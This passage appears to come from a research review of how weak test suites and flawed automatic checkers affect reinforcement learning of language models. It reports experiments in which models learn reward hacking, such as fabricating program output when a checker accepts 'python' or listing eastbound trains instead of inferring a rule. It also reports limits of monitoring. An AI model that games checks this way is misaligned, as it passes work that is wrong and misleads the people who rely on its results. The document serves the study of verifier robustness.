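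If the errors are random, each wrong program is rewarded one time in ten and each correct program every time, so training favours the correct programs. If the errors are persistent, a tenth of the wrong programs always pass and the rest never do. Training can remove the ones that never pass, but it does not favour the correct programs (5% of the original total) over the wrong ones that pass (9.5%), because both are always rewarded. If training raises both in proportion, the model ends up writing wrong programs 66% of the time, the figure from the opening formula, even though J is positive here as it is with random errors.

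Training on a weak suite could even lead the model to settle on a wrong program. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several answers earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. They derive this for correct answers, but a wrong program that always passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one. By the same mathematics, it would displace the correct programs if it were the most common passing program at the start.

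We can therefore learn little about gaps in a suite from experiments with random noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of programs. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without noise. With 30%, it was about two points lower. The intervals are wide, and at 20% they include losses of up to 2.9 points.

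Reversing a whole group's results also reverses the credit for every program in it. If this happens with probability p, the average credit is (1 − 2p) times the original, excluding the experiment's fixed penalty for bad formatting. When p is 20%, the average credit is 60% of the original and still favours the programs that pass. Reversing results for individual programs lowered scores more. At a rate of 10%, the best score averaged 0.864, compared with 0.891 when the same share of whole groups was reversed.

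Plesner and colleagues draw the noise again each time a task comes up, so it doesn't consistently reward the same wrong program. They state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Their noise-free reward comes from MBPP's original three tests per task, the same weak suites that Zhang studied. Any persistent errors in those tests therefore affected the baseline, the noisy runs and the final scores. The experiment shows how well training tolerates additional random errors, but not how well it tolerates a weak suite.

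### When the same trick works on every task

Persistent errors can do much more damage when one behaviour triggers them everywhere. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They had an exact checker and could add errors to it deliberately. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B after 500 steps:

| Error added to the checker | Correct answers after training |
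|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two words had different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start and usually still worked through the sum. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the credit that the exact checker would have given to outputs with a given trigger. Common triggers with a negative average tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive average tended to stop improvement early.

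A low error rate at the start did not guarantee good training. In one comparison, accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but training went worse than when the researchers accepted near misses on both sides. However, a trigger does no harm if the model never uses it. Another model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" and learned as if the checker had no errors.

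They also made the "python" rule unreliable, so that the word earned a reward only half the time. The model stopped exploiting the rule, and training was only slightly slower than with the exact checker. Since the trigger was the same, this is good evidence that the error's reliability caused much of the damage.

The triggers also worked on every problem, so a habit that earned reward on one problem would earn it again on the next. Most gaps in MBPP's suites are probably specific to a single task, so a mistake that passes three tests for balanced brackets earns no reward on a sorting task. This could explain much of the difference between Zhang's results and these, though the models and tasks also differ.

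But test suites can share gaps. If no suite in a collection tests an empty list, a model could stop handling empty lists without losing reward. Suites from a single generator seem especially likely to share such gaps. None of the studies described here tested this, but a related experiment shows how a shared gap can affect training.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to infer rules from examples, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The weak checker tested only whether an answer gave the right label to each train in the examples. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains without finding any rule:

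```
eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1). ... eastbound(train9).
```

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with a weak checker and one with a stricter checker. The stricter checker renamed all the trains and cars before testing an answer, so a real rule still worked but a list of the old names failed. With the weak checker, a gap between the weak and strict scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the strict checker it stayed near zero.

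*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on errors in automatic checkers, puts the start of that divergence at about step 250. A problem that appears later can therefore fail to show up in error rates from the first few hundred steps. But the comparison covers one kind of task, and Helff and colleagues report only one model trained with each checker.

### Attacking the checker before training

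Sampling from an untrained model finds the mistakes it already makes, but it can miss tricks the model would learn later. Fuzzing, which means feeding software many unusual inputs to make it fail, can reveal some of these tricks. Ray generates wrong answers of known kinds and runs each one through the checker and a stricter version. Any answer that the checker accepts but the stricter version rejects points to a weakness to fix.

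Such weaknesses were easy to find in Ray's deliberately flawed checkers. A search with access only to the rewards found an accepted wrong answer within four tries in all 100 trials with the maths checker and all 100 with a checker for commands that models send to other software. A second search, which kept and altered high-scoring answers, reached an average reward of 0.97 from the maths checker, but the stricter version accepted only 15% of the answers.

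Ray did not train a language model, and both searches chose from answers he had written in advance. The results show that a search guided only by rewards can find such weaknesses, but they don't show how often a language model would find them.

Watching the rewards during training cannot replace these checks. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect accepted errors from the training record alone if its only information about correctness is the checker's verdicts. For example, the five tests for clamp accept both the correct function and the version that returns the midpoint for every value inside the range. The training record would be the same whichever of the two the specification asked for, so a monitor could not use it to tell which one is wrong. The monitor would need outside information, such as results from a stronger suite or a person's review of a sample of accepted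 programs.

### Mutation scores and coverage as forecasts

None of these experiments measured the mutation score or coverage of the test suites before training. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies published up to September 2026 and describe none that compares either measure with false acceptances during training. They also found no training studies of checker errors on agent tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, for which the only evidence comes from audits of the tests.

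The closest substitute is Zhang's sampling audit. Zhang calls the programs a model writes during training "natural mutants" because each wrong one, like an artificial mutant, tests whether the suite can reject it. Natural mutants differ in that they come from the model itself, so they include the kinds of mistake it actually makes.

Zhang has released the audit scores for every task, so someone could run a mutation tool on the reference solutions for the same 250 tasks and check whether the suites with low mutation scores were the ones that rewarded wrong code. Coverage would probably separate the tasks less well, because three tests often execute every line of such short programs.
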